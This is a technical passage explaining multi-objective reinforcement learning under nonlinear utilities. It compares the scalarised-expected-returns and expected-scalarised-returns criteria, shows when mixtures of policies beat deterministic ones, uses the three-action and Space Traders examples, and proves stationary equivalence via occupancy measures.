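# Optimal policies when a nonlinear utility is applied to expected vector returns

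## Vector returns, utility functions and where the average is taken

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. In the standard version, each action earns one number, and the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the largest total on average. Many practical problems have more than one aim. A reservoir operator wants to store water for irrigation and also keep the lake low enough to prevent floods, and a doctor wants a treatment that works and has mild side effects. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each aim its own entry in a reward vector and uses a utility function to turn the totals into one score. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prefer this to a single hand-made reward, partly because an engineer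 who fixes the weights in advance makes trade-offs that the people affected should decide.

If the utility function is a weighted sum of the totals, the theory of ordinary reinforcement learning carries over almost unchanged. If it is nonlinear, it matters whether one averages the totals over many runs and scores the average, or scores each run and averages the scores. When one scores the average, the best behaviour may involve choosing at random or acting differently at different times, the usual algorithms can miss it, and an agent that reconsiders partway through may depart from it.

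### The model

The problem is set in a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, a distribution μ over starting states, a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards, and a reward function **R**. Only the reward function differs from the single-objective model. At each step, it returns a vector of d numbers, one per objective.

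An episode is one run of the process from its start. Its return vector is the total reward on each objective,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the reward vectors of successive steps. When an episode has a fixed number of steps, authors usually drop the discounting and set γ to 1, and both running examples below do so.

A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action in each situation, while a stochastic policy gives probabilities over actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state; a non-stationary one may also depend on the time step or the history of the episode. These distinctions rarely matter in single-objective problems. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) restates the classical theorem that, with additive rewards over an infinite horizon,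 some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal. The theorem does not extend to nonlinear utilities over several objectives.

G can vary from episode to episode because the environment and the policy may both involve chance. Its average under a policy is the expected return vector, v(π) = E[G | π]. Two such vectors may have no order. For example, if one policy averages (9, 1) and another (4, 4), the first policy is better on one objective and worse on the other. Without further information, we can compare the vectors only by Pareto dominance. One vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

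The utility function u supplies the missing information by mapping each vector to a single number. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes the usual assumption that u increases with each objective and may or may not be linear.

### Two orders of averaging

To choose a policy, one must also decide what u applies to. Roijers and colleagues separated two criteria that earlier work had mostly left implicit. The first is the scalarised expected returns criterion, SER:

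maximise u(v(π)) = u(E[G | π]).

The second is the expected scalarised returns criterion, ESR:

maximise E[u(G) | π].

SER averages the return vectors and then applies the utility, whereas ESR applies the utility to each episode's return vector and then averages the resulting numbers.

For a linear utility, u(x) = w·x with a fixed weight vector w, the order makes no difference:

w·E[G] = E[w·G] = E[w·r₀ + γ w·r₁ + γ² w·r₂ + …].

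The first equality holds because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, so SER and ESR give every policy the same score. The second holds because weighting the reward vectors before adding them over time gives the same result as weighting their total. One can therefore replace each reward vector with the single number w·r and solve the problem with any standard algorithm.

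The first equality fails whenever u is nonlinear and returns vary. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the variation comes only from the environment. One action leads, with equal probability, to a state that gives a reward of (3, 0) at every later step or to one that gives (0, 3). The other action always leads to a state that gives (1, 1). The utility is the product of the two objectives' returns. If c is the discounted number of rewards, the risky action has an expected return vector of (1.5c, 1.5c), so its SER score is 2.25c², compared with c² for the safe action. But every episode of the risky action leaves one objective at zero, so its ESR score is 0, below the safe action's c².

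When the utility function u is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that a policy's SER score, u(E[G]), is at least as high as its ESR score, E[u(G)]. The two scores are equal if every episode produces the same return vector.

### First example: three actions

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) provides the simplest running example. After one step with no reward, the agent chooses among three actions with return vectors (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The environment is deterministic. The utility is u(v) = log v₁ + log v₂, known in economics as Nash social welfare. It equals log(v₁v₂), so it ranks vectors by the product of their entries and favours balance.

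| Policy | Expected return vector | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (9, 1) | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Second action | (4, 4) | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| Third action | (1, 9) | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| First or third, each with probability ½ | (5, 5) | log 25 ≈ 3.22 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |

Under ESR, a random choice's score is the weighted average of its actions' scores, so it can't exceed the best single action's score, and the agent should take the second action, (4, 4). Under SER, choosing between the other two actions with equal probability is optimal, because the average return of (5, 5) is both balanced and larger than (4, 4). Each episode under this policy still ends at (9, 1) or (1, 9), the two outcomes that the utility function ranks lowest.

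The second action is never optimal under a linear utility. The first action is best when the first objective has more weight, and the third is best when the second objective has more weight. With equal weights, the first and third actions tie because their returns each sum to 10, while the second action's return of (4, 4) sums to 8.

### Second example: Space Traders

The second example adds a second decision and random failures. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) introduces a problem called Space Traders, in which an agent carries a shipment from its home planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it picks one of three routes. The indirect route is slow and safe, the direct route is quicker but exposes the ship to pirates, and teleportation takes no time but fails more often. A failure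 ends the episode. The first objective is 1 for a successful return to A and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the probability of success. The second is the negative of the travel time.

| Leg | Route | Probability of success | Reward on success | Reward on failure | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | Indirect | 1.0 | (0, −12) | n/a | (0, −12) |
| From A | Direct | 0.9 | (0, −6) | (0, −1) | (0, −5.5) |
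| From A | Teleport | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| From B | Indirect | 1.0 | (1, −10) | n/a | (1, −10) |
| From B | Direct | 0.9 | (1, −8) | (0, −7) | (0.9, −7.9) |
| From B | Teleport | 0.85 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.85, 0) |

Three routes out and three routes back make nine deterministic policies. Each is identified by two letters, so DI means direct out and indirect back. We can calculate the expected return vector of DI one leg at a time. The outward leg takes 5.5 on average. The agent reaches B with probability 0.9 and then takes 10 to return, which adds 9 on average. The expected total is 14.5, and the probability of success is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

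| Expected return vectors | Indirect from B | Direct from B | Teleport from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect from A | II: (1, −22) | ID: (0.9, −19.9) | IT: (0.85, −12) |
| Direct from A | DI: (0.9, −14.5) | DD: (0.81, −12.61) | DT: (0.765, −5.5) |
| Teleport from A | TI: (0.85, −8.5) | TD: (0.765, −6.715) | TT: (0.7225, 0) |

The goal is to travel as fast as possible while keeping the probability of success at 0.88 or more. The utility function is u(v) = v₂ if v₁ ≥ 0.88, and minus infinity otherwise. Vamplew and colleagues write "at least" in their prose but use a strict inequality in their formula. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) reuses the problem and requires 0.88 or higher. That reading is safer because, under the strict inequality, an agent free to randomise could always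 save a little more time by bringing its probability of success closer to 0.88, so no best policy would exist.

Only II, ID and DI of the nine policies meet the threshold. DI is the fastest of the three, so it is the best deterministic policy under SER. It also dominates ID, which succeeds equally often but takes 5.4 units of time longer. TI takes only 8.5 units of time but falls short of the threshold by 0.03.

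ESR applies the utility function to the return from each episode. In any one episode the first objective is either 1 or 0, and a 0 gives a utility of minus infinity, so any policy that can fail has an expected utility of minus infinity. ESR therefore selects II, the only policy that never fails. The trader would take 22 units of time instead of 14.5 to guarantee success, which the stated goal does not require. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that ESR is the wrong criterion here.

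### Which criterion fits which problem

The usual rule is that SER suits a policy that runs many times and ESR suits one where the single episode matters. Hayes and colleagues illustrate it with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, late arrivals do no harm as long as early ones make up for them, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed on its own. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) illustrate SER with a company that processes large numbers of videos a day on its servers and cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay. Their example for ESR is a patient who undergoes a course of treatment once.

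Roijers and colleagues add a second condition for SER, that returns accumulate across episodes, for example because the same user runs the policy each time. Repetition alone is not enough, because a hospital may apply the same treatment policy to thousands of patients and none of them experiences the average. Roijers and colleagues describe a policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient mild side effects with little relief. Its averages look excellent, and it has the same structure as the even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9).

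*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a related class of problems, where the objective is a nonlinear function of how often the agent visits each state. Applying this function to the expected visit frequencies implicitly assumes infinitely many trials. The paper shows that when the agent gets only a few trials, the resulting policy can be significantly worse than the best one.

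In the three-action example, suppose the user's utility depends on the average return vector of n episodes, and the agent tosses a fresh coin in each. For n = 1, the even mix has expected utility log 9, about 2.20. For n = 2, the tosses agree half the time, which gives an average of (9, 1) or (1, 9), and differ half the time, which gives (5, 5). The expected utility is then about 2.71, still below the 2.77 that the second action guarantees. For n = 3, the mix reaches about 2.91, which exceeds the second action's utility. As n grows, it approaches the SER score of log 25, about 3.22. The SER score therefore ranks these two policies correctly once the user averages over at least three episodes, but a problem with rarer or more extreme outcomes could require far more.

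Some problems do not fit wholly under either criterion. Mertens and colleagues argue that effects on several timescales can matter at once. Their example is a firm that wants a low average time per order to keep costs down, but also loses its reputation if a few customers wait very long. Lowering the average calls for SER, and avoiding the long waits calls for ESR. They add a third criterion, which applies the utility to the reward at each time step and sums the results. It suits harms that can occur in a single moment.

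The main example from Mertens and colleagues involves all three criteria. Three workers of unequal skill share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and a schedule runs for 30 days. A worker can be injured by a large dose in one day, a high total over the month, or a moderate average sustained for years. Mertens and colleagues trained one agent for each criterion and a fourth on the product of all three utilities. The ESR agent rotated the workers so that each stayed near the monthly limit, but sometimes exceeded the daily one. The SER agent protected the two more skilled workers and sacrificed the third. The per-step agent mostly kept workers on the tasks that matched their skill, and the combined agent sacrificed the least skilled worker even more than the SER agent did.

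The SER result is surprising because Mertens and colleagues had reasoned beforehand that SER would spread exposure as evenly as possible. But their S-shaped utility curve flattens beyond the limit, so further exposure lowers utility only slightly once a worker is far past it. The experiment is weak evidence about the criteria because each agent used a different learning algorithm, with three random seeds each, and some of the contrast may come from the algorithms. The argument that one problem can contain several timescales does not depend on this experiment.

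Mertens and colleagues see a gap in the literature here, part of which is filled by the framework of Kim and colleagues. This framework maximises h(E[f(G)]), where f acts on each episode's return vector and may produce several numbers, and h acts on the averages of those numbers. The criterion is SER if f leaves the vector unchanged, and ESR if f produces a single utility and h leaves its average unchanged. For the firm with impatient customers, f could return both the time an order took and a penalty for a long wait, and h could combine the two averages. A per-step harm can be added as another entry in the reward vector. The mixed problem then becomes an SER problem with a longer vector, provided the agent keeps track of the rewards it has already collected. However, Kim and colleagues require h to be concave, and the S-shaped curves in the toxicity example are not.

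## When a mixture of policies is strictly better than any single one

Whether an agent gains by randomising under SER depends on the set of expected return vectors it can reach and on the shape of the utility function. The simplest way to randomise is a mixture policy, which draws one of several base policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. If it draws policy πᵢ with probability pᵢ, its expected return vector is

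v(mix) = p₁v(π₁) + p₂v(π₂) + … + pₙv(πₙ),

because in the long run a fraction pᵢ of its episodes are ordinary episodes of πᵢ.

In *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2009) proposed two methods for mixing deterministic policies that a learner had found by first turning several objectives into one number. They reported that the mixtures matched the user's preferences better than deterministic policies alone could.

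### The shape of the achievable set

The achievable set contains every expected return vector that some allowed policy attains from the given start. If the agent may use mixtures, this set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Mixing the policies that attain those two points, in varying proportions, gives every point on the segment.

The set is also a polytope (a polygon when there are two objectives), and deterministic policies attain all its corners, if the problem has finitely many states and actions, has a fixed starting state or distribution, and either discounts rewards or ends after a fixed number of steps.

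In the discounted case, mixing deterministic stationary policies gives every expected return vector that any policy can achieve. A problem with |S| states and |A| actions has a finite number of these policies, |A|^|S|. Mixing them produces every point of their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains their vectors. Suppose that some policy, however complicated, had a vector x outside the hull. A plane would then separate x from the hull, so some weight vector w would make w·x larger than w·v for the vector v of every deterministic stationary policy. But w·**r** is an ordinary single-objective reward, and for such a reward some deterministic stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy. This contradicts the assumption, so no policy has a vector outside the hull. The same proof covers a finite horizon if the deterministic policies may depend on the time step.

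Roijers and colleagues use this argument with positive weights to show that mixtures of deterministic stationary policies are enough to cover the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. They credit the result to the 2009 paper on mixtures, as does *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023). In practice, this makes the search much smaller, because an agent that may randomise needs only the deterministic policies that are best for some weighted sum and can build the rest by mixing them.

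Several papers prove the full polytope result under slightly different conditions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves it for a finite horizon and a single starting state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves it for discounted problems and assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting state, an assumption the argument above does not need. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a counterpart for long-run average costs.

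*Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* deals with average rewards in the general case, where the process can settle into one of several groups of states and never leave it. In this case, however, the best policy under constraints is in general both random and non-stationary.

The starting distribution has to be fixed because each expected return vector is an average over starting states, so changing the distribution moves the corners of the set of achievable vectors. Roijers and colleagues point out that a policy can be worth keeping for one starting distribution but not for another, which does not happen with a single objective.

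In the three-action example, the achievable set is a triangle with corners (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The edge from (9, 1) to (1, 9) passes through (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. If the agent can randomise, (4, 4) is therefore not optimal under any utility function that increases with each objective.

The expected returns of the nine deterministic policies in Space Traders form a polygon with six corners: TT, TI, II, ID, DD and TD. The other three policies, DT, IT and DI, lie strictly inside it. DI is the best deterministic policy for the trader's goal, but some mixtures are both safer and faster than DI. Two edges of the polygon connect TT (0.7225, 0) to TI (0.85, −8.5) and TI to II (1, −22). For any increasing utility function, some point on these edges is optimal, so these three policies are enough to build an optimal one.

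Li and colleagues also show that neighbouring corners almost always come from policies that differ in a single state. The six edges of the Space Traders polygon follow this pattern. For example, TT and TI differ only in the route back, and TI and II only in the route out.

### Which utility functions reward mixing

If u is linear, a mixture's score is the weighted average of its base policies' scores, so it cannot exceed the best of them. The same holds if u is convex, since then

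u(p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ) ≤ p₁u(v₁) + … + pₙu(vₙ) ≤ the largest u(vᵢ).

Some corner is therefore always optimal, so a deterministic policy suffices. With u(v) = v₁² + v₂², for example, (9, 1) and (1, 9) each score 82, while their even mix, (5, 5), scores 50, so a user with this utility wants the agent to specialise.

A strictly concave u favours balanced returns and has exactly one best point in the achievable set. If that point lies on an edge or inside a face, a mixture that achieves it is strictly better than every deterministic policy, unless a deterministic policy has exactly the same return vector.

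The three-action example shows this with u(v) = log v₁ + log v₂. Suppose the agent chooses the three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Kim and colleagues write the problem as

maximise log(9p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃) + log(p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃).

The two entries of the expected return vector sum to 10 − 2p₂, and two numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are equal. The product is therefore at most (5 − p₂)², which is largest when p₂ = 0. The entries are then equal only when p₁ = p₃ = ½, so the even mix is the unique optimum.

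Strict concavity makes it possible for a mixture to be strictly better than any single policy, but does not guarantee it. Suppose the user cares k times as much about the second objective, so that u(v) = log v₁ + k log v₂. On the edge between (9, 1) and (1, 9), the best point has v₁ = 10/(1 + k), as long as this lies between 1 and 9. For k = 4 the optimum is (2, 8), which the agent reaches by choosing (9, 1) one time in eight and (1, 9) otherwise. For k of 9 or more, the best point is the corner (1, 9), so the agent should never randomise.

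A mixture can be strictly better even when the utility is not strictly concave. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study the generalised Gini function, which sorts the objectives from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight. This function is concave but piecewise linear. With a weight of 0.7 on the worse objective and 0.3 on the better one, (9, 1) scores 3.4, (4, 4) scores 4 and (5, 5) scores 5, so the even mix scores highest again. Their proposition is that, for a concave welfare function like this one, some stochastic policy does at least as well as every deterministic policy. But this is true for any utility if deterministic policies count as a special case of stochastic ones, so the case for randomising rests on examples like this one, where the gain is strict.

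When the utility function is neither concave nor convex, a mixture may or may not be better than every single policy. Suppose the user awards one point for each objective whose average reaches a target. With a target of 4.5, the even mix reaches both targets and scores 2, while (9, 1) and (1, 9) score 1 each and (4, 4) scores 0. With a target of 7, no policy can reach both, so either extreme action is optimal, and the even mix scores 0.

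The same example shows why such functions are hard to maximise. If the target stays at 7 but reaching it on the second objective earns two points, an agent that always takes (9, 1) scores 1 and gains nothing by shifting a little probability to (1, 9). If it keeps shifting, its score falls to 0 and stays there until the second objective's average reaches 7, when the score rises to 2. Always taking (9, 1) is therefore a local optimum but not a global one. Adding a small multiple of v₁ + v₂ would make the utility strictly increasing, but the local optimum would remain because v₁ + v₂ is 10 for every mixture of (9, 1) and (1, 9). This cannot happen with a concave u, because any local optimum over a convex set is then also global.

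### A test for whether a small mix helps

There is a simple way to check whether a policy with vector v can gain from a little randomisation. Suppose the agent follows another policy, with vector w, in a small fraction ε of its episodes. Its expected return vector becomes v + ε(w − v). If u is differentiable at v, its score becomes

u(v + ε(w − v)) = u(v) + ε ∇u(v)·(w − v) + a remainder that shrinks faster than ε.

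The gradient ∇u(v) is the vector of rates at which u rises with each objective. If ∇u(v)·(w − v) is positive, a small enough ε gives a strictly higher score.

At (4, 4) in the three-action example, the gradient of log v₁ + log v₂ is (1/4, 1/4). With these weights, (9, 1) scores 10/4 = 2.5 and (4, 4) scores 8/4 = 2, so the agent can raise its utility by sometimes taking (9, 1), even though (9, 1) alone has a lower utility than (4, 4). Taking (9, 1) in 10% of episodes and (4, 4) in the rest gives an expected return of (4.5, 3.7), whose product is 16.65 instead of 16.

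The test shows which way to shift the mixture, but not how far. If the agent mixes only these two actions, the best share for (9, 1) is 4/15, or about 27%, which gives an expected return of roughly (5.33, 3.2) and a product of 17.07. Beyond this share the product falls, reaching 9 when the agent always takes (9, 1).

We then apply the test again at the new point, where the gradient is about (0.19, 0.31). The second objective has the larger weight because it is now scarcer. With these weights, (1, 9) scores 3 and the current mix scores 2, so the agent should add some of (1, 9) as well. At (5, 5), the gradient is (1/5, 1/5). Both extreme actions and the current mix score 2, and (4, 4) scores 1.6, so no action scores higher than the current mix.

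If u is concave, this proves that (5, 5) is optimal. A concave function never rises above its tangent plane, so u(w) ≤ u(v) + ∇u(v)·(w − v) for every w. If the last term is zero or negative for every achievable w, no policy beats v. Only the corners need checking, because a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at one of them. The test is therefore an ordinary single-objective problem with the reward ∇u(v)·**r**. This also determines how much of Bellman's equation still holds under SER.

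Without concavity, failing the test proves much less. For example, the convex utility u(v) = v₁² + 2v₂² is 83 at (9, 1) and 163 at (1, 9). Weighted by the gradient at (9, 1), which is (18, 4), (9, 1) scores 166, (4, 4) scores 88 and (1, 9) scores 54, so no small change helps. The agent would stay with (9, 1), although switching completely to (1, 9) would almost double its utility. A convex u guarantees that some deterministic policy is optimal, but finding it may require comparing many such policies. A problem with ten states and three actions has 59,049 deterministic stationary policies.

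Maximising a weighted sum of the returns instead of the nonlinear utility may not find the best mixture, even with the right weights. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if stochastic policies are available, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum for some strictly positive weights. But weights that make a mixture optimal also make its base policies optimal. In the three-action example, (5, 5) is optimal only with equal weights, and both extreme actions then tie with it, so an ordinary learner may return either of them.

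Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend minimising a different score, the Tchebycheff function, which is the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its best attainable value. In the three-action example, the best attainable value is 9 for both objectives. Equal weights give (5, 5), and doubling the weight on the first objective gives about (6.33, 3.67). Changing the weights thus moves the solution along the edge, which a weighted sum of the objectives cannot do.

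### The best mix in Space Traders

The trader's utility has no gradient where the probability of success equals the threshold of 0.88. It is still concave, because any mix of two policies that meet the threshold also meets it, and the mix's expected travel time is the weighted average of theirs. The problem is therefore to find the highest point of the polygon where v₁ ≥ 0.88.

That point lies on the edge between TI and II. If the trader uses II with probability q and TI otherwise, the probability of success is 0.85 + 0.15q. Setting this to 0.88 gives q = 0.2, and the expected return vector is

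0.8 × (0.85, −8.5) + 0.2 × (1, −22) = (0.88, −11.2).

We can check that no other policy does better by scoring all nine deterministic policies with the weighted sum 90v₁ + v₂. TI and II both score 68, DI scores 66.5, and the other six score less. No mixture can exceed 68 either, so any policy with a success probability of at least 0.88 has v₂ ≤ 68 − 90 × 0.88 = −11.2. The weight of 90 means that, along the edge between TI and II, each extra percentage point of success takes 0.9 more units of time.

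When Vamplew and colleagues introduced Space Traders, they mixed the same two policies in different proportions to get an example that dominates DI. Their mix of 65% TI and 35% II is both safer and faster than DI, but it is not the fastest mix that meets the threshold, as the table shows.

| Policy | Probability of success | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|
| DI alone | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| 65% TI, 35% II | 0.9025 | 13.225 |
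| 43.2% TT, 56.8% II | 0.88 | 12.49 |
| 60% DI, 40% TI | 0.88 | 12.1 |
| 80% TI, 20% II | 0.88 | 11.2 |

The best mix takes 3.3 fewer units of time than DI, for two reasons. DI lies below the edge, so a mix of TI and II with the same success probability, 0.90, takes only 13 units, a saving of 1.5. Lowering the success probability to 0.88, which is all the goal requires, saves the other 1.8. No deterministic policy allows this second saving, because none has a success probability between 0.85 and 0.90.

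The mix of TT and II shows why it matters which policies one combines. Both are corners on the useful side of the polygon, but they are not neighbours, and the line between them passes below TI. For this reason, Roijers and colleagues warn against mixing policies that are not adjacent. With two objectives, finding neighbours is easy because one can sort the corners along the front. Li and colleagues point out that with three or more objectives, finding which corners share a face takes considerable work, even if one knows all the corners.

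TI and II both return by the indirect route, so the trader can carry out the best mix with one random choice at the start. It teleports out with probability 0.8 and takes the indirect route out with probability 0.2.

### How many policies a mixture needs

Both examples need only two base policies. More generally, Carathéodory's theorem implies that with d objectives, mixing at most d + 1 deterministic policies is enough to produce any achievable vector, however many states the problem has.

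The proof shows how to shorten a mixture of more than d + 1 policies. For such a mixture, there are numbers c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, that sum to zero and satisfy c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0. Replacing each probability pᵢ with pᵢ − tcᵢ therefore changes neither the total probability nor the expected return vector. The agent can increase t from zero until some probability reaches zero, then drop that policy. It can repeat this step until at most d + 1 policies remain.

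If u increases with each objective, an optimal mixture needs at most d policies. Some optimum lies on the boundary of the achievable set, because from any interior point the agent could raise every objective a little. A boundary point lies on a face with at most d − 1 dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most d policies can achieve it.

Some problems with d objectives need a mixture of d policies. Suppose three actions have the return vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the utility is the sum of the logarithms of the expected returns. Any mix of only two actions leaves one objective at zero, so the utility is minus infinity. The best policy chooses each action one third of the time.

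Similar limits apply in constrained Markov decision processes, where the agent maximises one expected return while keeping M others above or below set thresholds. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) shows that if some policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy, which uses one per state. At most M states therefore require a random choice. Space Traders is an example with M = 1, and its best policy uses exactly one extra action, at planet A.

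The number M comes from linear programming. Altman (1999), as Roijers and colleagues note, proposed several linear programs for constrained problems. In a common version, the unknowns are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state, known collectively as the policy's occupancy measure. Each of the |S| states has a balance equation matching arrivals to departures, and each of the M constraints adds one further condition. A linear program with |S| + M conditions has an optimal solution in which at most |S| + M unknowns are nonzero. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one action, which leaves at most M extra actions across all states.

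This bound also applies to a general increasing utility function u. Let v* be any optimal vector. Maximising the expected return on the first objective among policies that match or exceed v* on the others is a problem with d − 1 constraints. Its solution is at least as good as v* on every objective, so it is also optimal for u. An agent with d objectives therefore needs at most d base policies if it randomises once per episode, or at most d − 1 extra actions if it randomises state by state. The next section explains how to convert one kind of policy into the other.

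Limiting the number of extra actions does not limit the number of random choices, because a stationary policy that randomises in one state does so each time it returns there, possibly for ever. Feinberg and Shwartz addressed this in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995). According to Roijers and colleagues' summary, the agent needs at most M random choices, all within some finite number of steps N, and can follow a deterministic stationary policy after that. The 1996 paper calls this limit on randomisation in any one run a "pleasing aesthetic property". It may also matter in practice, for example if people have to approve or audit every random choice.

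### Variation between episodes

A mixture can have an excellent average return while its individual episodes differ widely. Vamplew and colleagues raise this objection to their own mixture in Space Traders, arguing that for many problems a deterministic policy with more consistent outcomes may be preferable. Roijers and colleagues raise the ethical objection that it may be inappropriate to decide a patient's treatment by tossing a coin.

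In Space Traders, the ship under DI returns successfully after 16 units of time in 90% of episodes and fails after 1 unit in the other 10%. Under the best mixture, it returns after 10 units in 68% of episodes, returns after 22 units in 20%, and fails immediately in 12%. The standard deviation of travel time is about 6.3 for the mixture and 4.5 for DI. About three quarters of the mixture's variance comes from the random choice between TI and II, and the rest comes from teleportation failures. A customer who needs a predictable delivery date might reasonably prefer DI, although it takes 3.3 units longer on average.

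Kim and colleagues observed the same effect in policies trained on fixed datasets. In one experiment, a taxi serves two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. It can carry one passenger at a time and has 50 steps per episode, so it loses time if it moves between the groups. Over 100 episodes, the ESR policy consistently served both groups. The SER policy served only one group in each episode and varied which one, so it balanced the groups only on average. In a maze with three objectives, the SER policy had higher expected returns than the ESR policy, but its returns varied much more between episodes.

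As in the hospital example, whether this counts against SER depends on whether anyone experiences the average. The SER score depends only on the average vector, so u(v) leaves out a user's dislike of variation, and a better optimiser will not fix that.

One remedy is to change the criterion. Kim and colleagues define a family of objectives with a parameter α, which controls how much of the curvature applies to each episode's returns and how much to the averages. At α = 0 the criterion is ESR, and at α = 1 it is SER. In the taxi experiment, episodes devoted to one group gradually became more common as α rose. Halfway through an episode in which the taxi had already served the first group three times, the ESR policy switched to the second group, the SER policy continued with the first, and a policy with α = 0.45 chose between the two at random. The user still has to choose α, and it is not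 obvious how its value relates to an acceptable amount of variation.

Another remedy is to keep SER but allow only deterministic policies. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that problems with random transitions still need methods for finding the best deterministic policy. In Space Traders that policy is DI, which lies strictly inside the polygon, so it does not maximise any weighted sum of the objectives.

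## Randomising once per episode or at every state

A mixture policy makes its only random choice before the first step, whereas a stationary stochastic policy draws a new action each time it reaches a state and keeps no record of earlier draws. The two kinds of policy can usually attain the same expected return vectors, even though a mixture can coordinate its actions over a whole episode. The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action rather than by how it chooses actions.

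### Counting actions

The occupancy measure, which appeared above as the unknowns of a linear program, is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s:

d(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

Summing d(s, a) over the actions gives d(s), the expected discounted number of visits to s. (Without brackets, d is still the number of objectives.) Li and colleagues multiply these counts by 1 − γ to make them probabilities, but nothing below depends on this.

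Let **r**(s, a) be the mean reward vector for taking action a in state s. The expected return vector adds up these rewards, each multiplied by the number of times the agent earns it:

v(π) = Σ d(s, a) **r**(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. So v(π) is linear in the occupancy measure. It is not in general linear in the policy's action probabilities, because a change of action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others.

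The counts have to be consistent with each other. An agent can be in state s′ only because it started there or because it moved there, so

d(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) T(s′ | s, a),

where the sum again runs over all states and actions. These flow equations, one per state, hold for every policy, including one that uses the whole history or a coin tossed at the start. The reason is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent came to choose that action.

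### Every policy has a stationary equivalent

Take any policy π and define a stationary policy π̄ that copies its relative frequencies:

π̄(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s).

π̄ can have any action distribution in states that π never visits. If γ is below 1 and the starting distribution is fixed, π̄ has the same occupancy measure as π, and therefore the same expected return vector.

To prove this, replace d(s, a) with d(s)π̄(a | s) in the flow equations. They become

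d(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ d(s) P̄(s′ | s),

where P̄(s′ | s) is the probability that π̄ moves from s to s′, and the sum runs over states. The visit counts of π̄ itself, d̄(s), satisfy the same equations. Subtracting one set from the other shows that the difference e(s) = d(s) − d̄(s) satisfies

e(s′) = γ Σ e(s) P̄(s′ | s).

If we take absolute values of both sides and sum over all s′, the total of |e(s)| is at most γ times itself, because the probabilities of moving from s to each next state sum to 1. Since γ is below 1, this total must be zero, so the two policies visit every state equally often. They also divide each state's visits among the actions in the same proportions, so they take each action there equally often.

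The proof does not use any property of the utility function u, so if a policy maximises u(v(π)), its stationary equivalent does too, whether u is concave, convex or discontinuous.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the return vectors of stationary policies form a convex set. They report that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregularly shaped. Their proof shows that, unless a policy is already optimal for some weighted sum, small changes to its action probabilities can move its return vector in any direction. They also point out a shorter proof that uses the occupancy measure, which they trace to earlier work on constrained Markov decision processes. The average of two stationary policies' occupancy measures still satisfies the flow equations, so dividing each d(s, a) by d(s) gives a stationary policy whose return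 vector is the average of the original two.

Li and colleagues cite a theorem from Altman's book on constrained problems: the occupancy measures of stationary policies form a polytope, and every point in it is a mixture of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Their version covers only stationary policies, but the equivalence extends it to policies that use history. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that stationary policies are also optimal under constraints in discounted problems with countably many states and actions.

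### The conversion in Space Traders

Suppose the trader uses TT in half of its episodes and II in the other half. The expected return vector is

½(0.7225, 0) + ½(1, −22) = (0.86125, −11).

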